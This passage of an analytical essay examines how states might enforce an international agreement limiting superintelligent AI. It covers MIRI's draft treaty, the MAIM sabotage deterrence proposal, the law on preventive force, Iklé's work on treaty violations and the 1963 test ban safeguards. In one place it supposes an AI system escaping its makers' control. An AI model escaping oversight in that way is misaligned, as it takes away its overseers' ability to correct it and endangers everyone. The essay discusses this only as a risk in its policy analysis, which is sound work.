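| Verification | Led by a new international agency | Led by the US and China, with a technical body to coordinate |
| Amendments | Any member can block them | The council alone decides |
| List of approved training methods | No | Yes |

The book's treaty resembles the Baruch Plan in its voting rules, because a majority could order an inspection in China or the US over that country's objection. The November report restores the veto, which makes it easier to imagine either superpower signing but much harder to use the agreement's own procedures against one of them.

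No later draft has replaced the November text. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, still describes it. On 15 July, Scher and colleagues (2026) published a conference paper with the same title as the November report. It keeps the limits of 10^24 and 10^22 FLOP and refers readers to that report for the full articles. None of the posts that MIRI's governance team had listed by 9 September 2026 announces a newer draft.

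### Who would judge the evidence

In the case of the Chinese factory, China could veto the inspection, because the draft doesn't bar members from voting on their own cases. The US would then have to rely only on its own intelligence. It could still attack lawfully under the agreement, since neither version requires a council vote before a Protective Action. Under the November draft, it could also block a finding that its attack had been unjustified.

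Scher and colleagues expect the US and China to rely mainly on their own intelligence services. The technical body would share everything it learned with both countries, and whistleblowers who exposed secret projects would receive asylum. They hope the short deadlines would persuade states to wait for a ruling. They concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks is necessary for its security, but argue that explicit conditions at least make abuse harder.

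Explicit conditions would help other countries recognise a flimsy pretext, but they would help less against an honest mistake. The United States supported its 2003 case against Iraq with satellite photographs and recorded conversations, but the weapons it alleged did not exist. A government misled by similar evidence could complete every step in the draft, publish a sincere statement and still bomb an ordinary factory.

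### Whether a nuclear power would accept a strike

The promise not to retaliate covers only Protective Actions that meet the draft's requirements. A government that denied cheating would also deny that the attack met them, so it could retaliate without admitting to a second violation. The commitment problem recurs here because a government that knew it was cheating would already have broken the agreement's main promise, and the attacker would be relying on it to keep a lesser one while its data centres were being destroyed.

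The promise might work better between the two superpowers when a third country is the target. If the US destroyed a data centre in a small state friendly to China, Beijing would already have agreed not to defend it. Scher and colleagues intend this, since they want it to be clear that members would not obstruct each other's reasonable actions.

They expect world leaders who understood the danger to be willing to use limited force against rogue projects. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) likens the agreement to a defensive military alliance in which former enemies unite against an urgent common threat. Such an alliance lasts only while its members agree about the threat. The defector in the opening case is a founding member that has changed its mind, perhaps because its scientists now think they can control the system.

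The precedents in Scher and colleagues' report are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the American and Israeli bombing of Iran in 2025 and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1998. They are inconclusive because neither country had nuclear weapons or had signed a promise to accept such attacks. In a separate post, MIRI considers a state that believes it can reach superintelligence before anyone can stop it. Other countries would probably try to sabotage the project, but if they had their own chips and doubted that sabotage would work, they might abandon the agreement and join the race. The threat of force is therefore least reliable against the states with the most chips and the best defences.

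A reader could accept that superintelligence would probably be fatal and still think that threatening to bomb a nuclear power would make matters worse. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's argument into separate claims and finds that Yudkowsky and Soares argue "far less fully" for a treaty as the best way to avert catastrophe, and for enacting one now, than for the danger itself. MIRI's best answer is that every alternative also ends in disaster if someone builds the system, so even a dangerous deterrent may be worth having. The strength of that answer depends on how likely the threat is to work and how likely extinction would be without it.

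### Leaving without the right to resume

The November draft allows withdrawal on the same grounds as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it requires 12 months' notice instead of three. During that year the departing member must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment, and help the others confirm that it can no longer build dangerous AI. After leaving, it remains subject to Protective Actions if it tries to build such AI.

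A departing state would therefore lose chips it could have kept under monitoring if it had stayed. Withdrawal would free it from inspections and meetings but not from the ban. A government that wanted to resume training would do better to cheat in secret, or to announce its withdrawal and keep its chips anyway. The authors call their terms a barrier to withdrawal but admit that such barriers are hard to enforce, since sanctions did not stop North Korea.

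They suggest stronger versions that rely less on bombing. The US and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. They could also keep important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. A government might be more willing to lose its chips to a switch than to missiles, but it would have to trust that its rival wouldn't use the switch without cause.

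Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, would allow members to withdraw with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project took about four months, so this much notice would let members respond before they fell behind. The period is fairly short for an international agreement, since only 28% of a sample of 86 had shorter ones. He also warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom, especially if the other members can't switch off its AI infrastructure.

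MIRI would see Finke's four months as a head start in a race, but its own draft agreement gives a dissatisfied superpower very few lawful choices. The agreement has no end date, and because the council decides by consensus, either superpower could keep the limits in place indefinitely. If Chinese scientists became convinced that they had made superintelligence safe and American scientists disagreed, China could neither lift the limits nor leave and continue its work. Finke instead proposes that members set up an organisation at the start to specify, after a fixed period, the conditions for relaxing the limits.

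A state at parity could not easily withdraw from the agreement by arguing that circumstances had changed. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows that argument only for fundamental changes that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks the rise of an outside competitor might qualify. A member's own progress probably wouldn't, since the parties would have expected the follower to catch up.

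### What international law allows

Both MIRI texts base Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter otherwise forbids force between states unless the Security Council authorises it. A training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The commentary on the book's treaty says its writers are not well versed in international law, and neither text explains how Article 51 would apply.

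Many lawyers accept that a state may use force against an imminent attack, although others read Article 51 more literally. The classic test comes from the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River, set the steamboat on fire and sent it towards the falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

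MIRI's procedure fits this test badly. A state that had waited five days for an explanation, then tried sanctions and appealed to the UN, could hardly claim it had no time to deliberate. An emergency strike on a nearly finished training run would come closer, but the attacker would still have to show that an armed attack was coming. The draft requires only that the target "imminently intends" to conduct forbidden activities, so the imminent event could be the start of a training run. Both texts call such a strike pre-emptive, but in most cases it would be preventive.

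A more flexible test of imminence would help MIRI's case. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that imminence should also depend on the likely scale of an attack and on whether there would be another chance to stop it. If superintelligence would make later defence impossible, the last weeks of training might be the final chance to act. But Bethlehem was writing about armed attacks by groups such as terrorists. An AI system's escape from its makers' control would be an accident, which is hard to describe as an armed attack by the state that built it. Governments have also resisted broad claims of self-defence. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, which Israel had justified as self-defence.

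Under treaty law, states can instead respond to cheating by suspending or ending the agreement. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows this after a material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A secret training run above the cap would almost certainly qualify. In a treaty between two states, the injured party may act alone. In a larger treaty, the other parties must all agree, though any one of them may suspend its own compliance if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a serious breach of an arms limit could. The US has never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

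Article 60 would thus allow the victim of cheating to restart its own training, which would resume the race that MIRI wants to prevent. It gives the victim no right to attack the cheater.

A clause in an AI agreement could not create a right to use force against a country that never joined, because a treaty cannot remove the rights of a state that has not consented to it. The UN Charter also overrides any conflicting treaty obligation, and most lawyers think no treaty can set aside the ban on aggression.

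The law is less clear between members of the agreement. A state may lawfully invite foreign forces onto its territory, so signing the agreement might count as consent in advance. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in grave circumstances such as genocide. But lawyers disagree about whether earlier consent remains valid once the government objects, as the target of an air strike surely would. When Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, it relied on a 1960 treaty that allowed it to "take action" to restore the island's constitutional order, and lawyers still dispute whether that included force. A state that had withdrawn from the AI agreement could argue even more strongly that its consent had ended, regardless of the withdrawal clause.

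The Security Council could authorise an attack and remove most of this doubt, but the US and China could each veto a resolution against themselves. MIRI's draft lists an appeal to the Council among the steps that should normally precede a Protective Action. If a veto blocked that appeal, the draft would still allow the attack, but signing an AI agreement would probably not make the attack lawful.

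## Deterring defection by threatening sabotage

A government can threaten a rival's AI projects without a treaty permitting it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predicted that great powers would make such threats and argued that the threats could help keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time. They named the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age.

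They argue that a rival would fear for its survival whether or not the state building superintelligence kept control of it, and would therefore rather disable the project than wait to see how it turned out. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else could counter them, and might find a way around other countries' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger as well. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that China would stand by during such a project.

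They expect sabotage to follow an escalation ladder. A worried state would start with espionage, then try covert sabotage of a rival's training runs, and then open cyberattacks. If those failed, it could physically attack data centres or their power supply, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the rival a chance to back down at each step, and the attacker may learn that a mild measure is enough.

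Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are urging anyone to attack. They think states will have these options and motives regardless, and they want to make the resulting standoff safer. They recommend that governments explain the escalation ladder to each other and say which projects they would regard as dangerous. They also want governments to develop cyber options good enough to make missiles unnecessary, and to learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services. Finally, they recommend building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and opening them to some form of inspection.

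Each side would also have to leave its AI projects exposed to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up most missile defences so that neither could hope to escape retaliation. On this view, moving data centres into bunkers would be as provocative as building a missile shield.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

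Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it has happened. MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A project that could give a rival dominance |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Effect of the response | Devastates the attacker's country | Delays or destroys the project |
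| What each side leaves exposed | Its population | Its AI projects |

A leader can keep the peace under MAD by doing nothing, but may lose everything by doing nothing under MAIM. The threat of sabotage therefore works only if the leader is willing to attack a country that has not attacked anyone. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls this "AI preemption" and likens it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, although most such attacks would be preventive rather than preemptive.

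In a February 2026 essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND Corporation analyst Michael Mazarr objects that MAIM "inverts" the logic of MAD. He thinks the nuclear peace rested on each side knowing that a first strike would be futile because the other could always retaliate, whereas MAIM would make first strikes a standing policy.

Hendrycks and Khoja had already replied that the nuclear comparison was mainly a teaching aid and that the case for MAIM rests on features of AI. This answers several objections. For example, MAIM doesn't need an arsenal that can survive a first strike, because nobody has to retaliate. But if MAIM and nuclear deterrence work so differently, the decades without a nuclear war are not much evidence that MAIM would be stable.

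### With a treaty or without one

In its simplest form, MAIM could replace a treaty. Each state would rely on its own spies and cyber forces, and would refrain from seeking dominance because it expected sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think a version with agreed verification and enforcement would be more stable. They also doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without a way to detect and stop violations. *Superintelligence Strategy* states that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged".

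If MAIM backed a treaty, the treaty would set the limit and provide for inspections, while the threat of sabotage would give each side a way to act before a violation succeeded. The follower in the opening case would know that neither secrecy nor a lawful withdrawal would protect its data centres. The treaty would not have to authorise force, as MIRI's draft does, or rely on the target's promise not to retaliate.

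Combining the treaty with a threat of sabotage has a weakness, because the two cover different things. Suppose the follower breaks the treaty by training a model with twice the permitted compute. If the model gives no one dominance, the former leader would hardly risk a war over it, and the follower would know this. It could then try three times the limit. A project that complied with the treaty but relied on much better algorithms might also frighten the other side into sabotage. Treaty limits would have to be close to the point of real danger for the threat to be believable, but far enough from it to leave time for a response.

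Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest a joint off-switch, which would let states halt a project without attacking it. They hope the standoff will eventually end with several states developing superintelligence slowly, under shared supervision, after negotiating how to divide the benefits. The states would still need a way to guarantee that division once the superintelligence existed.

### What parity does to the threat

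MAIM is a response to the gap between two states' AI, regardless of how advanced either state's AI is. It is hard to dominate a country whose systems are almost as good as yours. Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that China was only about six months behind the US, and thought that steady progress or the theft of a model might keep the gap small. A defender of MAIM conceded in a comment on their article that two states confident of staying close would have less reason to sabotage each other. By this reasoning, both sides should be calmer if the follower catches up.

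The same commenter warned that a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability if AI systems took over AI research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state automates its research six months before the other and that the AI systems work ten times as fast as people. When the second state automates, the first has already made five years' worth of progress at the old rate. Even a one-month lead would produce ten months' worth. Two states could therefore be at parity by every test and still each have a reason to sabotage the other just before either automates its research.

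Both states would also be open to attack. Delaying one would put the other ahead, so a state that lost six months of work would have a strong reason to set its rival back by as much. The commenter also counted theft as sabotage, since stealing a rival's model closes the gap. Between equals, theft might be less dangerous than other forms of sabotage because it leaves both projects running.

Parity between the United States and China would not help a third country. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia, which has a weak AI industry and a large nuclear arsenal. They think such a state might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

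### Where the line would be

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to *Superintelligence Strategy* within weeks, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Their most basic objection, as Mazarr later restated it, was that there is no obvious threshold for attacking. AI improves gradually, whereas a missile launch is a single event. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could exploit this by "salami slicing", taking many small steps towards superintelligence, none of which seems worth a war.

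Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no human researchers involved. They would treat this as grounds for disruption, and they distinguish it from research in which AI only assists people.

Work can pass from assistance to autonomy gradually, though, so a state could cross the line in steps too small to provoke a response. In 2026 Rendall and colleagues wrote that the early stages of self-reinforcing AI progress had arguably begun, since AI coding agents already played a crucial role in AI engineering. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who later helped write its draft agreement, also objected that a line at automated research comes too late. Rivals would have no time to respond if the remaining steps took days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have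 those steps taking months to years, and that inspections could support earlier lines if the projections were wrong.

Their second answer is that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, gives a similar example. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet the uncertainty probably makes it more careful.

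This is a good reply to the claim that deterrence requires an exact threshold, but the former leader still faces a harder problem. Ambiguity may make the follower cautious, but it doesn't help the former leader decide whether to attack a particular training run. A blackout or an intruding aircraft at least gives a government a definite event to respond to.

### Whether a rival could see it crossed

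Even a clear line can't deter a rival if nobody can see who has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM relies on spies who would be watching the wrong things. Chips, data centres and total computing power are visible, but new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data are harder to see and can matter just as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost far less to develop than its American competitors, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said that it had surprised them.

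Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for intelligence services to follow, and that a dozen or more laboratories may share the work across many sites. Spying also creates tension, because an agent who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may learn how to build it too, and the rival cannot tell which the agent was trying to learn.

The US might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China is racing to superintelligence. It might also miss a new design and fail to act in time. Arnold fears that each government, knowing the other could attack over a false alarm, would want to strike first.

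Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say critics wrongly blame MAIM for a danger that comes from superintelligence itself. They argue that states unable to see each other's progress would be just as frightened if nobody had proposed MAIM. They propose more transparency, supported by inspections and checks on chip locations.

They are right about the source of the fear. But bad intelligence is more damaging to a policy of attacking based on intelligence than to a policy of waiting, so poor visibility is still a particular problem for MAIM. Rehman and colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

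Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives a state the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot see, and it needs the inspections to see it. The only solution he finds is to threaten the rival's other assets until it allows inspections, which he compares to blackmail. The reply from September 2025 suggests that deterrence could begin with ordinary espionage and develop into agreed verification. That would solve the problem if espionage is already good enough, which Arnold disputes. A treaty signed while relations were good could also solve it by providing for inspections before anyone needed to make threats.

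### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI (the most advanced at any given time) depends on hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is poor, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money that its competitors would put into better models.

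Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a rival could use these weaknesses to stop a project for good. The owners could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Abecassis notes that engineers who discover a spoiled training run can go back to the last good copy. In the war games he had seen, which he admits were a small sample, American and Chinese players regularly sabotaged each other's projects, slowing both sides but stopping neither. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

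Sabotage that only delays the defector may still be useful. If the defector is six months ahead, a six-month delay restores parity, and the former leader can use the time to negotiate or resume its own work. Sabotage can keep one state from getting superintelligence alone even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. The critics pay too little attention to this. But the delay has to be at least as long as the lead, and automated research could turn even a short lead into an enormous gap in capability.

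The reply about vulnerability is strongest for the years in which it was written, but a government planning for defection has to consider a later date, and a careful defector would begin by protecting its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, prefer mutual deterrence to a race, but they warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Losing the lower steps of the escalation ladder would remove most of the opportunities to back down.

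Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state which hardened its projects and refused to negotiate would reveal its belligerent intentions, and that others could then consider unspecified "sober next steps". Mazarr recommends that the US hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure to make attack less tempting, and would combine this with mutual pledges not to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour a more resilient AI industry. Two governments with different theories could easily misread each other. If China buried a data centre, an American government that followed MAIM would see preparation for a bid for dominance, while one that followed Mazarr might see a sensible defence.

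### Whether a leader would order it

Leaders see training a large AI model as a normal commercial activity, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that they would come to see it as a reason to bomb a data centre in time, especially while experts disagreed about what superintelligence could do. They also think a state could deter sabotage against it. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might decide that sabotage was riskier than letting the US go ahead. Delaney adds that China seems to have no long-range missile that the US could recognise as carrying a conventional warhead.

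Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks. They expect opinion to change as officials understand the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject the charge by Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that sabotage can be proportionate self-defence.

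This argument makes espionage and cyber preparations believable, but it doesn't show that a president would order a missile strike on a nuclear power because of a forecast. The American nuclear threat against cyberattacks, cited as proof that vague threats work, also counts against the argument. If that threat deters China from attacking the American power grid, it should also deter China from attacking American data centres, at least by methods that do comparable damage.

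Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, because the risk of disruption is itself a deterrent. Acting secretly would certainly reduce the risk of retaliation. But they also want early attacks to tell the rival that it has crossed a line. The rival won't get that message if its engineers blame faulty hardware for a ruined training run or don't know which country is responsible, so a government has to choose between hiding its role and sending a warning.

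### Whether the threat would change the rival's mind

Abecassis tests MAIM against a checklist from the deterrence literature. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing the red line. The deterring state must be able to describe the line clearly and monitor it, and it must have the means and the will to act. The threatened losses must exceed what the rival hopes to gain, and the rival must care about losses at all.

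Abecassis thinks the threatened loss is too small. If sabotage only destroys the project, a state that races and fails ends up roughly where it would have been if it had never raced. Rehman and colleagues make the same point. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to the defector, and it loses 5 if its project is ruined. It gains on average by trying unless sabotage succeeds more than 95% of the time. If the saboteur also threatens wider damage worth 100, a success rate of 49% is enough to deter it. This explains why Abecassis expects MAIM to slide from denial (making the project fail) into punishment (attacking things the rival values more), which he considers much more likely to escalate.

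The calculation assumes the defector is indifferent to risk. Abecassis acknowledges that a lower chance of failure might be enough to deter a cautious government, and that a frightened one might accept almost any odds.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The racer would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose safer methods if its rivals threatened only the most dangerous ones. They also doubt that any state would persist once it expected such a strong response. The first part of this reply is persuasive, but it supports a smaller claim than "mutual assured" suggests. A policy that slows a defector may be worth having even if it doesn't deter defection, but a government that expected deterrence might not prepare for its failure.

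Abecassis would draw the red line earlier, at chip manufacturing and large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can monitor more easily and attack long before a system is finished. MIRI's draft agreement did this seven months later. But governments would then have to forbid, and perhaps fight over, things that are not yet dangerous.

### How likely the standoff is, and how China sees it

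Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument, taking the US as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the US would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three steps hold. The estimates are one analyst's judgements, and he treats the steps as largely independent. At parity, the first figure would probably be lower, since neither side would be so far ahead.

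Mazarr doubts the first step more strongly. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, sooner in some fields than in others, and thinks discoveries would take years to become military power, so no single moment would justify an attack. If he is right, MAIM's critics have a stronger case about red lines, but there is also less reason to fear a sudden loss of power, the danger MAIM was meant to address.

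Western writers have produced most of the published debate about MAIM, and they report Chinese opinion second-hand. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts do not see a moment of great strategic disadvantage approaching and care as much about using AI as about having the best model. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

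Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones. But the two groups could agree that AI is strategically important and still disagree about what it will lead to. If Beijing regards a large training run as ordinary industrial policy, an American warning about a bid for dominance could look like a pretext for holding China back. And if Chinese leaders don't expect superintelligence to decide who rules the world, they have little reason to threaten American projects, so the deterrence would not be mutual.

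## Preparing for defection without planning to strike

A state can also make defection unprofitable by being able to recover from it. If its rival broke the agreement, the state would resume the work it had given up and improve its defences rather than attack, so that the defector gained little or nothing.

While governments were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, most of the debate was about how to detect a secret test. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that detection alone would not deter cheating, and that a government tempted to break the ban also had to fear that the consequences would outweigh its gains. He made this point in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) and developed it in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

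### What should follow detection

Iklé considered four reactions to a violation. World opinion might condemn the violator, but he thought the public forgot too quickly for this to do lasting damage. The injured state might respond politically, for instance with sanctions. It might take military measures to reach the position it would have had without the agreement, such as carrying out the tests it had given up. Or it might go further and build stronger forces than it would have wanted if nobody had cheated.

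A cheat has nothing to lose if the worst it fears is that both sides will return to where they would have been without the violation. Iklé summed up its view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose, with invented numbers, that an undetected violation is worth 10 to the cheat and that the other side detects 80% of violations. If detection only restores that position, the cheat still expects to gain 2. If detection also leads to a build-up that leaves the cheat 5 worse off, it expects to lose 2. Iklé therefore had more faith in measures that went beyond restoring that position. They required what he called a "double sacrifice" from the injured state, which would have to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

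Iklé expected democracies to find this difficult. *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) recounts his reasons. The public would want evidence that looked authoritative and impartial. Some people would oppose any military response because it might lead to nuclear war. A government might also value its long-term policies more than punishing a violation it could no longer undo. Elections could add to the problem. In 1936 British Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin told the House of Commons that he would certainly have lost if he had campaigned for rearmament a few years earlier, when Germany was already rearming.

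Roberts thought governments were better prepared by 2001. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control agreements since Iklé wrote, many of which had their own procedures for handling suspected violations. Governments had also learned more about when sanctions work. But Roberts found few cases of a violator being brought back into compliance without a change of regime. America's allies often distrusted its evidence, partly because the Reagan administration had failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Governments also took little interest in violations that didn't threaten them, so Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea and East Asian states did little about Iraq.

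Roberts's findings are more hopeful because the violators, Iraq and North Korea, were isolated, so the major powers could at least try to act together against them. Roberts even considered preemptive strikes a possible response again, since mutual destruction no longer ruled them out against such states. If China or the United States broke an AI agreement, the violator would again be a nuclear-armed great power, and Iklé's pessimism would be the better guide.

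The injured state may also not want restoration. Roberts points out that the United States, which gave up biological weapons in 1969, was not going to rebuild them in response to Russian cheating. It preferred to rely on other forces and on defences. Similarly, a government that signed an AI agreement because it thought superintelligence would kill everyone could restore its position only by building the thing it feared. Its hedge can consist only of defences and better information, whereas a government that mainly fears falling behind has more options.

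That second government would have to recover quickly. In the example from the start, a forbidden run took about 290 days on 100,000 chips. Suppose both states have that many chips and the former leader discovers the follower's run after 90 days. The former leader would finish 90 days behind if it could start an identical run at once, but 210 days behind if it first needed 120 days to reassemble its researchers and prepare its software. A hedge can remove that 120-day delay, but only better detection can shorten the 90 days before discovery.

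### The safeguards of 1963

The United States learned in 1961 that restarting a suspended nuclear testing program can be slow. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped testing in late 1958, without a treaty or inspections. President Eisenhower declared a year later that the United States was free to resume, but it held back. Then, at the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. It exploded the first bomb within days and more than 50 by early November. The Americans carried out a small underground test in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until the following April.

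In March 1962, President John F. Kennedy said that his government had studied whether it could keep scientists and laboratories on standby in case another country broke an agreement, and had found this impossible. He said the best scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never take place.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers, supported it on condition that the government adopt four safeguards. Kennedy promised the Senate's leaders in writing to adopt them, and in September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

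| Safeguard | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| Continue testing underground | Carried out about 700 more tests by 1992 |
| Maintain modern weapons laboratories | Kept Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia at work on new designs |
| Stay ready to resume atmospheric tests | Kept a test base on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and a few aircraft fitted with instruments |
| Improve detection | Launched the first Vela satellites in October 1963 to watch for nuclear explosions |

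The full cost is hard to separate from ordinary military spending, because the United States would have paid for laboratories and many of the tests anyway. The exception is readiness for atmospheric tests, which the government bought purely as insurance and never used. Congress stopped funding the mission at Johnston Atoll in 1993. Kennedy's point about standby applied even to the aircraft, which scientists soon began using to study solar eclipses.

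The safeguards helped the treaty through the Senate. Neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again, but readiness deserves little of the credit. Both sides could keep developing weapons underground, so neither had a strong reason to leave.

The same freedom undermined the treaty's larger purpose. Its preamble set the goal of ending all nuclear tests for all time, yet the Soviet Union carried out almost 500 more. The safeguards also preserved institutions with an interest in further testing. Harold Agnew, who directed Los Alamos in the 1970s, later said that he and the head of Livermore had influenced President Jimmy Carter against a complete ban. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did much less to slow the arms race.

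An AI agreement with a similar hedge would let engineers keep training models below the cap. That would solve Kennedy's staffing problem, because they would have real work and stay in practice. But it would also let them find better algorithms, which could make the cap less and less useful. Setting the cap low enough to prevent this would bring back the staffing problem. The 1963 arrangement avoided this choice by giving up most of what a full ban would have achieved, so its success is weak evidence that a hedge could support a deep limit on AI.

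### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy applies the idea of recovery to the whole period in which AI overtakes people. The United States would make its "AI ecosystem" more resilient, so that a conflict or attack would not halt its progress. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Under the Rideout strategy, the United States would also develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled military capabilities as they appeared, giving priority to those that might lead to aggression or escalation. If a rival's AI became very good at finding American submarines, for example, the United States would look for new ways to hide them rather than attack the rival's data centres.

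The name comes from nuclear planning. In the 1950s the superpowers feared that a surprise attack could destroy their bombers before they took off. Albert Wohlstetter argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence was not automatic when both sides had nuclear weapons, and that its requirements were "stringent". By the late 1960s each side had enough weapons in submarines and hardened silos to expect some to survive a first strike. A president warned of an attack could then "ride out" the first blow, or wait to learn whether the warning was false.

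In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller explains that he and Frelinger borrowed the term more for this change between the two decades than for its original meaning. They want the United States to become able to withstand a surprise, and Frelinger calls time "an asset". They compare the AI race to running unmapped rapids, where staying upright matters as much as speed and the government has only limited control over the current.

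Rideout would help a government that discovered a breach, although Frelinger and Mueller did not design it to back a treaty and say it is not a strategy for restricting AI progress. A government whose research, power supply and military forces could survive several bad months would have time to check the evidence, consult allies and negotiate before deciding what to do.

The nuclear comparison is imperfect, though, because much more of an AI industry would have to survive to give the same reassurance. A state could lose most of its nuclear force and still deter an attack, since a few surviving submarines could destroy the attacker's largest cities. But an AI industry that lost 80% of its chips would be far behind an intact rival. Mazarr partly addresses this problem by proposing that the United States preserve the ability to retaliate with a wide range of tools, not just AI, so that no attacker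 could expect a strike to go unpunished.

Mazarr calls his own version "Resilient Equilibrium". Besides the pledges not to attack and the protected data centres, it includes better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind in AI. He would also prepare society more broadly, for example by protecting critical infrastructure and training people to keep services going when systems fail. The investment is hard to combine with a strict limit on AI, because a state that has agreed to stop training larger models can't keep up with a secret violator by spending more on permitted ones. It would have to detect the violation in time to change course.

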